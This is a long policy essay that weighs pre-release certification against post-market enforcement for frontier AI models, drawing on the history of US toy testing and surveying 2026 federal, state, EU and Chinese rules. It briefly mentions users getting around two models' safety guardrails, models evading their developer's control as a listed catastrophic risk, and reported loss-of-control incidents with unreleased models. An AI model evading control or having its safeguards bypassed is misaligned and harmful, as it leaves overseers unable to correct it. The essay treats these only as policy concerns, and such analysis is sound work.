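# Premarket certification or post-market enforcement for frontier AI models: what the testing of children's products shows

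## Two ways to police a product, and how toys came to be tested before sale

Governments can regulate products that can hurt people through premarket certification or post-market enforcement. Under premarket certification, a firm may sell a product only after an outside body has tested it and a certificate records that it passed. Under post-market enforcement, the firm sells first, and the government acts later if the product causes harm or breaks a rule, through incident reports, investigations, recalls, fines, stop orders and lawsuits. Legislators now face a choice between these methods, or a mixture of them, for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. In 2008, Congress required outside laboratories to test most children's products before they could be sold in the United States.

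Consumer products are regulated by these two methods and two others. A toaster falls under post-market enforcement. No federal official or outside tester has to clear it before sale, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency for household goods, steps in if toasters start fires. In most cases the CPSC must defer to voluntary standards that industry largely writes, according to *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. A walk-behind lawn mower falls under self-certification. The manufacturer must certify that its mowers meet mandatory safety rules, but it may rely on its own tests. A toy needs premarket certification based on tests by an outside laboratory. A new prescription drug needs premarket approval, also called licensing, the strictest of the four. The Food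 and Drug Administration must itself review the evidence and approve the drug before the company can sell it.

The government can still force a certified toy or an approved drug off the market, so the practical dispute is usually about whether to require checks before sale in addition to enforcement afterward, and how extensive those checks should be.

### How lead paint led to compulsory testing

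Before 2008, the law treated toys much as it treats toasters today. The Congressional Research Service report *Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008* describes the older system, which dated from 1972. The CPSC had to rely on a voluntary standard wherever the standard would reduce the risk enough and firms were likely to follow it. A manufacturer, importer, distributor or retailer that learned of a serious danger or a broken safety rule had to tell the agency at once. After a hearing, the agency could order a recall and let the firm choose whether to repair the product, replace it or refund the price. If a product posed an imminent hazard, the CPSC could ask a federal court to seize it.

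Since 1978, federal law had banned toys whose paint contained more than 0.06% lead by weight. But nobody outside the toy company had to check the paint before a toy went on sale.

On June 13, 2007, RC2 Corp., a toy company in Illinois, recalled about 1.5 million Thomas & Friends wooden railway toys because their paint contained lead. The toys came from China, and American shops had sold them since January 2005 for $10 to $70 each, according to CPSC's *RC2 Corp. Recalls Various Thomas & Friends Wooden Railway Toys* (2007). In September the company recalled about 200,000 more, some of which it had imported as early as March 2003, according to CPSC's *RC2 Corp. Recalls Additional Thomas & Friends Wooden Railway Toys* (2007).

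The old system worked in that RC2 reported the paint to the CPSC in May 2007, as the law required, and the recall followed within weeks. But by then some of the toys could have been in homes for almost two and a half years, and some of the September batch for longer. The June recall notice lists no injuries, but that is little reassurance with lead. CPSC officials told GAO that the effects of toxic substances can emerge slowly, and that the harm is hard to trace once products have reached consumers. Waiting for injury reports might therefore have delayed a recall for a long time.

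In December 2009, RC2 agreed to pay a $1.25 million fine but denied that it had knowingly broken the law, according to CPSC's *RC2 Corp. to Pay $1.25 Million Civil Penalty* (2009). For as many as 1.7 million toys, that is about 74 cents each.

RC2's recall was one of many that year. Representative Darlene Hooley put the 2007 total at nearly 30 million children's toys, in a statement Vote Smart published as *House Approves Hooley's Proposal for Toy Safety Certification*. In *House Passes Toughest Lead Standard in the World for Children's Products* (2007), Nancy Pelosi's office complained that the CPSC had 15 inspectors for imports and one full-time toy tester. Both were campaigning for a bill, so their numbers need some caution, but the Congressional Research Service also reported that the agency's staff and resources had shrunk considerably since the 1970s. A Senate subcommittee opened the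 hearings published as *Enhancing the Safety of Our Toys* (2007) five days after the June recall.

Congress responded with the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008 (CPSIA). The House passed the final version by 424 votes to 1 and the Senate by 89 to 3, and President Bush signed it on August 14, 2008. Inez Tenenbaum, who chaired the CPSC when it announced the RC2 fine, called the train recall "a catalyst for Congressional action".

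Congress changed several things at once. It cut the limit for lead in paint from 600 parts per million (the old 0.06%) to 90. It set new limits for lead in the rest of the product and for phthalates, chemicals that soften plastic. It made the toy industry's voluntary safety standard binding law, let the CPSC rather than the firm decide what remedy a recall should offer, and required outside testing. Because these changes came together, it is hard to measure what the testing achieved. A fall in lead levels could come from the stricter limits, the tests or the stronger agency.

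The detailed rule on testing and retesting took longer. The CPSC's commissioners adopted *Testing and Labeling Pertaining to Product Certification* (2011) by a vote of 3 to 2, and it took effect in February 2013. The agency expected the rule to make it more likely that someone would detect a bad product before it went on sale, but said only that the number of recalls could "potentially" fall.

### One painted train, from the factory to the shop

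Suppose an American company imports a red wooden train for two-year-olds, made in a Chinese factory, with metal axles and soft plastic couplings. Before selling the first batch, the company must send samples to an accredited laboratory, meaning one that an accreditation body has assessed and the CPSC has accepted for particular tests. The laboratory may be an independent business, or it may belong to a government or a toy manufacturer, though a manufacturer's laboratory must have safeguards against influence. The CPSC has accepted more than 600 laboratories worldwide, according to its *Initial Testing* guidance. It accepts them separately for each rule, so the company may need more than one.

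Four checks matter most for this train:

| Check | What it covers | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Lead in paint | The red paint and any other surface coating | 90 ppm |
| Total lead | Parts a child can reach, such as the axles and couplings | 100 ppm |
| Phthalates | Softened plastic a child can reach, such as the couplings | 1,000 ppm of any of eight phthalates |
| Small parts | The whole train, and any piece that breaks off in testing | Nothing may fit entirely inside a test cylinder |

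The laboratory tests the paint and the material beneath it separately. CPSC guidance does not count paint or electroplating as a barrier between the part and the child, so painting over a part that contains lead does not help the company. For some materials, the laboratory can use X-ray fluorescence, which identifies lead from the X-rays a material gives off and has made the lead tests cheaper.

CPSC guidance exempts the untreated wood in the train's body from the laboratory test for lead, because the agency has determined that such wood does not exceed the lead limit. The company can still be responsible if any part of the train within a child's reach contains too much lead, whether or not that part needed testing.

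The small-parts check is a mechanical test for toys meant for children under three. It uses a cylinder 1.25 inches wide, with a slanted floor that makes it between 1 and 2.25 inches deep. A train that fits entirely inside the cylinder fails. If the train is too big, the laboratory puts it through "use and abuse" tests, which imitate how a small child treats a toy. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the tester then places each piece that came loose into the cylinder, one at a time, without compressing it. Scraps of paper, fabric and string do not count. If a wheel comes off and fits in any position, the train fails.

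The toy industry's old voluntary standard, ASTM F963, adds more checks, including limits on arsenic, cadmium, mercury and several other elements. Here too the CPSC has exempted some wood from the laboratory test. The exemption, described in CPSC's *Toys* (2015), covers unfinished and untreated wood from tree trunks.

The company decides how many trains to send for testing, but the samples must give "a high degree of assurance" that the untested trains also comply. CPSC's *Periodic Testing* guidance offers only a rough illustration: one unit may be enough for a production run of 1,000 but not for a run of 1,000,000.

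The agency's staff had considered a more exact definition, which would have required 95% confidence that at least 95% of production passes (Butturini and Howell, 2010, *Requirements for Certification and Continued Testing of Children's Products*). If a share *p* of the trains is defective, the chance that *n* trains picked at random all pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a defect rate of 5%, that chance falls to about 5% when *n* reaches 3/0.05, or 60 trains, so 60 passes and no failures would give the required confidence. The staff did not adopt this definition, partly because the statistics are poorly suited to some manufacturing processes and partly because small producers would struggle with it.

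One laboratory result describes the whole batch if every train gets the same paint from the same tank, but if half the trains get paint from a cheaper supplier, testing one train at random has an even chance of missing the problem. Congress first told the CPSC to write rules for testing "random samples", then changed the phrase to "representative samples" in August 2011. The company therefore has to justify its samples as typical of the trains it does not test, but it does not have to choose them at random.

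Once the train passes testing, the company issues a Children's Product Certificate, a written statement that the product meets each rule that applies to it. The company makes this legal claim itself, based on the laboratory's results. The importer is responsible for the certificate for imported goods, and the domestic manufacturer is responsible for American-made goods. Starting July 8, 2026, the CPSC requires importers of most regulated products to file their certificates electronically with US customs, according to its *Third Party Testing Guidance*.

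The CPSC writes the rules, decides which laboratories' tests to accept and polices products once they are on sale, but it does not approve individual toys. A company with a proper certificate may print "Meets CPSC Safety Requirements" on the box, but it may not write "CPSC-approved" or imply that the agency tested the toy. The main difference from prescription drugs is that the government itself must approve a drug before it can be sold.

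CPSC's *Requirements Pertaining to Third Party Conformity Assessment Bodies* makes clear that a product must comply with the rules whatever its certificate states, so the certificate does not protect the company if the train doesn't comply. If the agency later buys a certified train and finds too much lead in the paint, it can investigate the manufacturer, the laboratory and anyone else in the supply chain to find out why the earlier test gave a different result.

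Passing once is also not enough if the factory keeps making the train. CPSC guidance gives the company three possible timetables for periodic tests:

- At least once a year, if it has a written plan that sets out the tests, their timing and the number of samples.
- At least once every two years, if it also runs a production testing plan, with its own inspections and process controls between the laboratory tests.
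- At least once every three years, if it does its continued testing in a laboratory accredited to ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. The CPSC expects mainly larger firms to use this option.

These are the longest gaps allowed between tests. A company should test more often if its paint samples come out close to 90 ppm or vary a lot between tests, or if its casting die is wearing out, since a worn die makes parts of a slightly different shape. An importer with little control over its factory may have to test every shipment as if it were the first. Toys with production runs of less than a year usually need no periodic tests. Congress has also allowed some relief for very small manufacturers, and firms can often reuse a supplier's test of a shared part.

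A material change requires a new test, whatever the timetable. A material change is one in design, manufacturing process or source of parts that could affect whether the train complies, including one whose effect the manufacturer missed but should have recognised. CPSC's *Material Change Testing* guidance uses a painted wooden toy car as its example. If the company changes its paint supplier, it needs to test only the new paint, and it can combine that result with the earlier ones to issue a new certificate. If it changes the supplier of the metal axles, it may need to retest the whole toy, because a different axle could let a wheel come off. Moving production to another factory also requires retesting and a new certificate, even if the design stays the same.

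The company must decide whether a change is material, since no official reviews changes in advance. It must keep records of its material changes, certificates and test results for five years, and the CPSC can ask to see them.

### What counts as release for an AI model

The train enters the market when an importer brings it into the country or a domestic manufacturer ships it to a shop, and that moment is easy to identify. A frontier model, however, can come into use in stages. Its core is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that the developer sets through training. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

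The developer's own staff usually use a new model first, for work such as programming and research. This internal use can begin well before the public knows the model exists. In a limited preview, the developer gives access to selected customers or outside testers. In a hosted release, members of the public or paying businesses use the model over the internet while the weights stay on servers the developer controls, as with ChatGPT. The developer can then monitor use, add restrictions, quickly replace the model with a new version or withdraw it altogether. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for download, as Meta did with its Llama models. People can then run and modify their own copies, which the developer cannot recall.

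In the ordinary sense, a model is released once people outside the company can use it, so a limited preview counts as a release and internal use does not. A law that required a certificate "before release" would therefore not cover internal use unless its drafters added it. The drafters would also have to decide whether a preview for a few hundred testers needs the same certificate as a service open to the public, and whether a model that has passed as a hosted service needs another test before its developer publishes the weights.

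## What rules a frontier model faces before and after release today

As of early December 2026, no act of Congress requires a frontier model to pass an outside test or win government approval before its release in the United States. But this year the federal government has used its export-control powers to remove two models from public use, and has delayed a third by asking its developer to wait. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, the European Union imposes binding duties on developers of general-purpose models, and China reviews AI services before they open to the public.

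### How a voluntary review came to work like a licence

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with breakthrough hacking abilities. The announcement led to Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2. The order created a voluntary process for federal agencies to review the national security risks of advanced models before their public release (Williams, *Trump's new AI executive order*, 2026).

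The order expressly states that nothing in the relevant section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. On paper, a developer could therefore decline the review and release its model anyway.

Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Mythos and on Fable, another Anthropic model. It used an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a named company that it needs a licence to export a particular item. According to Mills's *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (2026), the letter came after researchers found that users could get around the models' safety guardrails, and it was the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to a model's weights.

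The controls took both models out of public access, in America as well as abroad. Americans probably lost access because US export rules cover access by foreign nationals as well as shipments to other countries, and a company that serves anyone with an internet connection cannot easily exclude every foreign user.

On November 9, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to the general public, according to its announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Organizations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model without Fable's strong safeguards in those two fields. So the controls only suspended Anthropic's models, for five months at most in the case of the Fable line.

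This was post-market enforcement in its timing, since the government acted on a flaw discovered after release. It was also unusually quick and simple, because the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement by writing to the company, whereas the CPSC must hold a hearing before it can order a toy recall. Anthropic could also withdraw both models quickly because they were hosted. But the letter also worked as a licensing rule from then on, since Anthropic now needed the government's consent to offer the models abroad.

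OpenAI was the next developer affected. On June 26 it released GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview, to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had requested this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the restriction "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had planned an open launch. Twelve days later, on July 8, the news site Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

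For those 12 days, the arrangement worked much like premarket approval. Federal officials asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, and OpenAI released it more widely once they agreed. But no law backed the request, and nobody published a standard that the model had to meet.

The Center for American Progress argues that the controls on Anthropic made later requests hard to refuse, so the program is "voluntary" in name only. The Center is an advocacy group that strongly opposes this administration, and its evidence that OpenAI was pressured is mainly the timing. OpenAI may have had its own reasons to cooperate. Still, a company that had just seen a competitor lose public access to two models would have been reckless to ignore the next request. The Center concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It mainly objects that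 the president decides in secret, with no published test for a model to pass and no clear way to challenge the decision in court.

In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework that the June order had called for, but did not publish it. It was still unpublished on October 13, when Adam Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers and who has access to it. (Conner also wrote the Center's article, so the two pieces are one critic's view.) A company entering the frontier market for the first time cannot look up what the government will want from its model, whereas a toy importer can look up the lead limit, the test method and the list of accepted laboratories.

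On September 29 the White House announced an accord with leading AI companies, which SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. The accord contained four commitments but no deadlines. The companies agreed on deadlines in early December, at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Stan lists these deadlines in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

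The accord is voluntary and is neither premarket certification nor post-market enforcement. Its deadlines apply to companies, not to individual models, so a company could hire its auditor on December 31 and release a new model the next morning. The accord also sets no deadline for auditors to finish their work.

### Three bills that would put the government's power into law

Congress has passed few of its many AI proposals. In June, a bipartisan discussion draft called the Great American AI Act combined oversight of frontier developers with a voluntary federal testing program. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it would also have barred states for three years from regulating AI model development specifically. The draft's frontier provisions became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat,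 introduced on July 23. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, puts the time from draft to bill at seven weeks, which is fast for Congress.

In September, Senate negotiators considered tougher measures. Their draft included a duty of care for AI firms and a federal power to block unsafe models, and it would have overridden state AI laws, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others. It usually takes effect after release, when someone who has been harmed sues. The draft combined this duty with the power to block models, which takes effect before release.

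The same month, opponents blocked a separate Senate proposal to give the government 45 days' access to a model before its release. Such access gives officials time to run tests, but it amounts to premarket approval only if they can also stop the release.

By the first week of December, Congress had three serious frontier AI bills to consider. Hashim, Irwin and Ford compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. Two rely on independent verification organizations, private bodies that the government would license to audit AI developers.

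| Bill | Who tests | Who can block a release | Standard | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organizations | The government, by withholding approval | The government's conditions for approval | Hashim and colleagues give no date |
| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary | Government safety standards | Emergency halt orders almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |
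| FRONTIER Act, revised (Representative Lori Trahan) | Independent verification organizations | The government, if a model is dangerous | No binding federal safety standard | July version: federal rules within 180 days, company safety plans and audits from one year |

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. It is the only one of the three that would create full premarket approval, under which no advanced model could be released until the government agreed. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. The proposed system resembles drug licensing, except that the government would rely on evaluations by private verifiers. In September, Schiff had praised a somewhat different idea, "truly independent monitors" within the AI companies, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot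 Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026).

The SAFE AI Act would also create a premarket system. It would place government evaluators inside the companies to test a model both before the company used it internally and before it went to customers. A model would have to meet the government's safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could stop a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. As Hashim and colleagues describe the two acts, a model that meets the standards under SAFE can be released unless the Secretary steps in, while the MONITOR Act requires someone to approve a model before its release.

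Some of the SAFE draft has no counterpart in toy regulation. The CPSC can keep a dangerous toy off the market, but it can't control how quickly a company develops new toys. Under the draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, could require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow or what it puts into developing them. It could also require "meaningful human oversight" of the work. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

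The bill also has post-market provisions. Developers would be liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. A November outline promised incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three bills and the 18-month wait its biggest problem. Several generations of frontier models could appear in that time. The detailed testing rule for children's products took effect four and a half years after Congress passed the CPSIA, but toys changed little over those years.

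The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is the least prescriptive bill. Its July text would require a large developer to write and publish a safety plan, which the bill calls a frontier AI framework. The plan would explain which dangerous capabilities the company looks for, at what thresholds it would act, and how it decides whether to deploy a model or use it internally. An outside auditor would check once a year whether the company had followed its plan. The largest developers would also need a licensed verification organization to judge whether the plan, the company's governance and its handling of risks were good enough.

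"Good enough" has a definition in the July text. The safeguards must be adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

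- The model helps someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, with assistance that is not publicly available.
- The model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

A laboratory that tests red paint measures the lead and compares it with the 90 ppm limit. A verifier under this bill would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that may never have happened and weigh it against the model's benefits, and two competent verifiers could easily disagree. Each organization applying for a licence would propose its own benchmarks and methods instead of following one prescribed by the government. The regulator, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the organization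 only after finding them adequate. The verifier's work would also be more like inspecting the toy factory's quality controls than testing one train, because the bill defines an assessment as a review of the developer's plan, governance, monitoring and safeguards.

The July text also settles some questions about what counts as a release. A developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A preview for customers who put the model to work would count, but one for outside testers would not. Internal use is not deployment either, but large developers would have to report catastrophic risks arising from it. The bill calls its version of a material change a "substantial modification". One of its examples is publishing the weights of a hosted model, if doing so requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk.

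Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have to publish a transparency report at or before each deployment of a new or substantially modified model, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The report would cover the model's capabilities, intended uses, restrictions and risks, though the developer could redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details. No one would have to approve the report before the model's release. The Act would create a mixed system that leans toward enforcement. It would require disclosure at release, regular outside review of the company and incident reports afterward, and it would give the government a reserve power to block models.

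None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, but the June draft and the September Senate draft would have displaced at least some state rules. The SAFE AI Act is the only one with formal support from both parties, and Maloy is its only Republican sponsor. Obernolte, who led the July FRONTIER bill with Trahan, has not formally joined the revised version. The original, H.R. 9925, was still pending before House committees in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, which Democrats will control.

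### California, New York and Illinois

The binding American rules written specifically for frontier developers come from the states. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish documents on how they follow best practices for safety, and gives them a channel for reporting serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It also protects employees who report dangers and lets the state attorney general seek civil penalties (TechBriefly, *California enacts Transparency in Frontier AI Act SB 53*, 2025). Before or when releasing a new model, the developer must also publish a transparency report much like the one in the FRONTIER Act.

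California's law is mainly post-market. No official or outside tester has to read the documents before the model's release. The state can penalize a large developer for breaking its published safety plan, but the developer largely decides what the plan contains. A comparable toy law would let each company choose a lead limit, require the company to publish that limit on its website, and fine it for selling toys that exceeded the limit. This approach is weaker than a fixed limit, but it stops companies from secretly dropping their public safety promises.

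New York came closer to a premarket standard. In June 2025 its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would have judged the risk themselves, without needing a certificate, but would have broken the law if they judged wrongly and deployed the model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that dropped the ban and brought the text close to California's. The amended law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is also mainly post-market. It requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and it creates a state office to oversee them.

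Illinois has also passed a frontier law, and developers there also need no state approval before releasing a model. Published safety frameworks are common to state and international rules, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In 2023, by contrast, OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models.

### The European Union

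The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. Developers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model has if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the July FRONTIER text. Developers of these models must notify the European Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks they find, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents.

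A code of practice sets out the details, and developers may sign it to show that they comply. Signatories promise to send the Commission's AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards when they put the model on the market. They also promise to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, but Meta refused.

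The Commission does not approve models before release, but since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce these duties by demanding information, evaluating a model itself, imposing fines and, for serious risks, ordering a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This mixed system is closer to the American rules for lawn mowers than to those for toys, because the company does much of the testing itself. The code's use of outside evaluators brings the system somewhat closer to the toy rules, but a developer can comply with the Act without signing the code.

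### China

China's rules are the closest of these to premarket approval in binding law. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 15, 2023, require a company to complete a security assessment and make a filing before it opens a service to the public in mainland China, if that service could shape public opinion or mobilize people. Regulators have read this condition broadly enough to include general chatbots.

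The company, or an outside firm it hires, first tests the model against a national technical standard. The testers ask the model questions from a large bank and count the acceptable answers. They also check that it refuses the questions it should and still answers ordinary ones. The company then submits the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which can test the model itself before passing the filing to the national office. This is formally a registration, not a licence, but in practice the company cannot launch the model until the regulator accepts the filing.

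After launch, a provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model and report it, and the authorities can suspend a service that breaks the rules. China's system therefore also combines premarket and post-market rules, but its premarket part is much stronger than Europe's.

The tests behind a Chinese filing deal mostly with what the model writes, including political content, discrimination and commercial or privacy violations. They are weak evidence about whether the model could help build a weapon or evade its developer's control, so a filing does not show that a model is safe in the sense of the American bills. The Measures also cover only services offered to the public, so a company can use a powerful model internally without filing anything.

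## The case for certification before release

The case for testing frontier models before release has four premises. Some harms cannot be undone or compensated. The developer knows more about the model than anyone else and gains from releasing first. Users cannot inspect the model. And release is the last point at which one check can protect everyone.

Refunding parents for a recalled toy train doesn't remove the lead their child has already absorbed. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) makes a similar point about AI, warning of "catastrophic and possibly irreversible harm", for example from a biological weapon that a model helped someone build. Sexton concedes that such catastrophes were still theoretical in August 2026, though models' hacking abilities were already real.

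A developer has usually studied a model for some time before outsiders see it. In September, a coalition letter to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), complained that neither the public nor lawmakers have meaningful insight into what these models can do. Developers also have a strong reason to hurry. *What Should Be Done*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, says they recover much of a model's enormous training cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up. The essay uses this to argue against government delays, but it is also a reason not to leave the release decision to the developer alone, because a company that loses money each week it waits may read an ambiguous test result generously.

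A parent can't see lead in a toy's paint. Similarly, a programmer can tell whether a model writes good code, but not whether it would help a stranger engineer a virus. The people a model harms may not be its users. A hospital that loses its records in a cyberattack did not choose the model the attackers used, so careful buyers would not have protected it.

The case for checking a model before release is clearest when its weights will be open, because the developer can't withdraw them afterward. A developer can withdraw a hosted model, but it may already have done damage, or someone may have stolen the weights. Some hazards can arise before public release, so a first check at that point is too late. In its letter, the coalition cites loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models and asks for more examination before internal use as well.

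### Why the threat of lawsuits may not be enough

In principle, a company that had to pay for all the harm it caused would take every precaution that cost less than the harm it prevented. The economist Steven Shavell explained in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) why liability may not have this effect. The harm may exceed the company's assets, or the company may never be sued because victims can't trace the harm to it or the evidence has disappeared.

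Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage, and $200 million of extra safeguards would remove that risk. The expected damage is $1 billion, so the safeguards are well worth buying. But a developer with $10 billion in assets can lose at most $10 billion in lawsuits. Its expected loss is 1% of that, or $100 million, so it saves money by skipping the safeguards.

More generally, let *p* be the chance of an accident, *H* the harm, *A* the company's assets and *q* the chance that victims sue successfully. A precaution that removes the risk is worthwhile for society if it costs less than *p* × *H*, but worthwhile for the company only if it costs less than *p* × *q* × the smaller of *H* and *A*. Even a developer that could pay the full $100 billion would skip the safeguards if victims had only a one-in-ten chance of winning, because its expected loss would again be $100 million.

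Toys mainly illustrate the second problem. The effects of lead emerge slowly and a family may own dozens of painted objects, so the harm is hard to trace to one toy, and the factory may be out of reach of American courts. For frontier models, the limit on assets matters more. Several developers could probably pay for a $1 billion accident, the smallest property loss that counts as catastrophic in the July FRONTIER text, but none could pay for a pandemic.

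Shavell's argument applies to fines as well as lawsuits, since a company can't pay a fine larger than its assets. An order to withdraw a model avoids this problem because it works even against a bankrupt company, provided it comes in time to prevent harm.

Shavell also argued in favor of liability that companies often understand their own risks, and the cost of reducing them, better than regulators do, so a regulator may demand the wrong precautions. The developer's knowledge is therefore a reason against certification as well as for it, unless the process makes the developer share what it knows. Shavell concluded that it is often best to use liability and regulation together.

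### Evidence and trust

Requiring approval before release can force companies to share what they know and to find out things they would rather not know. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter traces how the agency's power to refuse a drug shaped companies' research. To get a drug approved, a company has to run trials that the agency will accept.

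The best-known case is thalidomide, a sedative that an American company applied to sell in 1960. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, repeatedly asked for better evidence of its safety. Her demands kept the drug off the American market long enough for doctors abroad to link it to severe birth defects.

In 1962 Congress also began to require proof that drugs worked. The FDA then reviewed the drugs it had cleared since 1938 on safety alone, and by 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Companies had sold these drugs without good evidence that they worked, and had little reason to pay for a trial that might show they didn't.

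The *Advanced AI Framework*, which Anthropic (2026) published in June, would also let a government agency bar a developer from deploying further models if the developer had not published the required risk reports, or if its outside evaluator had lacked the time or access to do the job properly. The developer would then have a commercial reason to produce the evidence, even if the agency could not judge the model itself.

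Carpenter has also argued that approval can help the market it restricts. If doctors can't tell good new drugs from bad ones, they may avoid new drugs altogether, and a credible check lets the good ones sell. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, argues similarly in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that technical leadership will matter little if people do not trust AI enough to adopt it.

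That trust depends on how the government reaches its decisions. Sexton points out that when officials lifted the export controls on Anthropic's Fable model, they did not explain what had changed to make it safe, so customers could not learn why the government now allowed it.

Carpenter himself has doubts about copying drug approval. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), he and Carson Ezell found several ways in which it fits frontier models poorly. The product is hard to define because developers keep changing a model and other firms build on it. Nobody can sensibly estimate the probability of some harms, and harm can spread well beyond the person using the model. Responsibility is also divided among the many firms that make and deploy it. Carpenter and Ezell thought that better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could ease some of these problems. The hacking incidents of 2026 have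 since made one kind of harm much easier to describe, but defining the product is no easier.

### What supporters of the toy law promised

In 2007 and 2008, the main promise from supporters of compulsory toy testing was that laboratories would find dangerous toys before the toys reached children. Consumer groups, including the Consumer Federation of America, argued that testing before sale would make toys and infant products safer. The case was stronger because the CPSC had few inspectors, and a law could make companies pay laboratories to test toys those inspectors would never see.

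In September 2007, after months of recalls, the largest American toy makers also asked the federal government to make safety testing mandatory, *The New York Times* reported in *Toy Makers Seek Standards for U.S. Safety*. They worried that parents had lost confidence in their products. A mandate would also bind their competitors, so their support was weak evidence that testing would make toys safer.

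### Who wants it in 2026

Sexton's memo, the plainest statement of this view, calls for a mandatory review of every frontier model before public release. A model that failed would stay off the market. Either CAISI or a licensed private verifier could conduct the review. Decisions to block a model would have time limits and be as reversible as possible. Defenders of critical infrastructure would get access first.

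Sexton's historical comparison is partly wrong because the memo lists cars with medicines and nuclear technology as things the United States vets before they reach the public. American carmakers, like lawn-mower makers, certify for themselves that their products meet federal safety standards. Sexton's stronger point is that a statute would add predictability to a veto the White House already exercises.

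In the June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposes a system like the one for aviation safety. Qualified third parties would test large models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse a release that posed unacceptable risks. Anthropic's full framework is more cautious than the comparison with aviation suggests. Anthropic presents blocking powers as a set of options, says lawmakers could start with something lighter, and would not require a government agency to approve each model. One option would require the agency to go to court before it could block anything.

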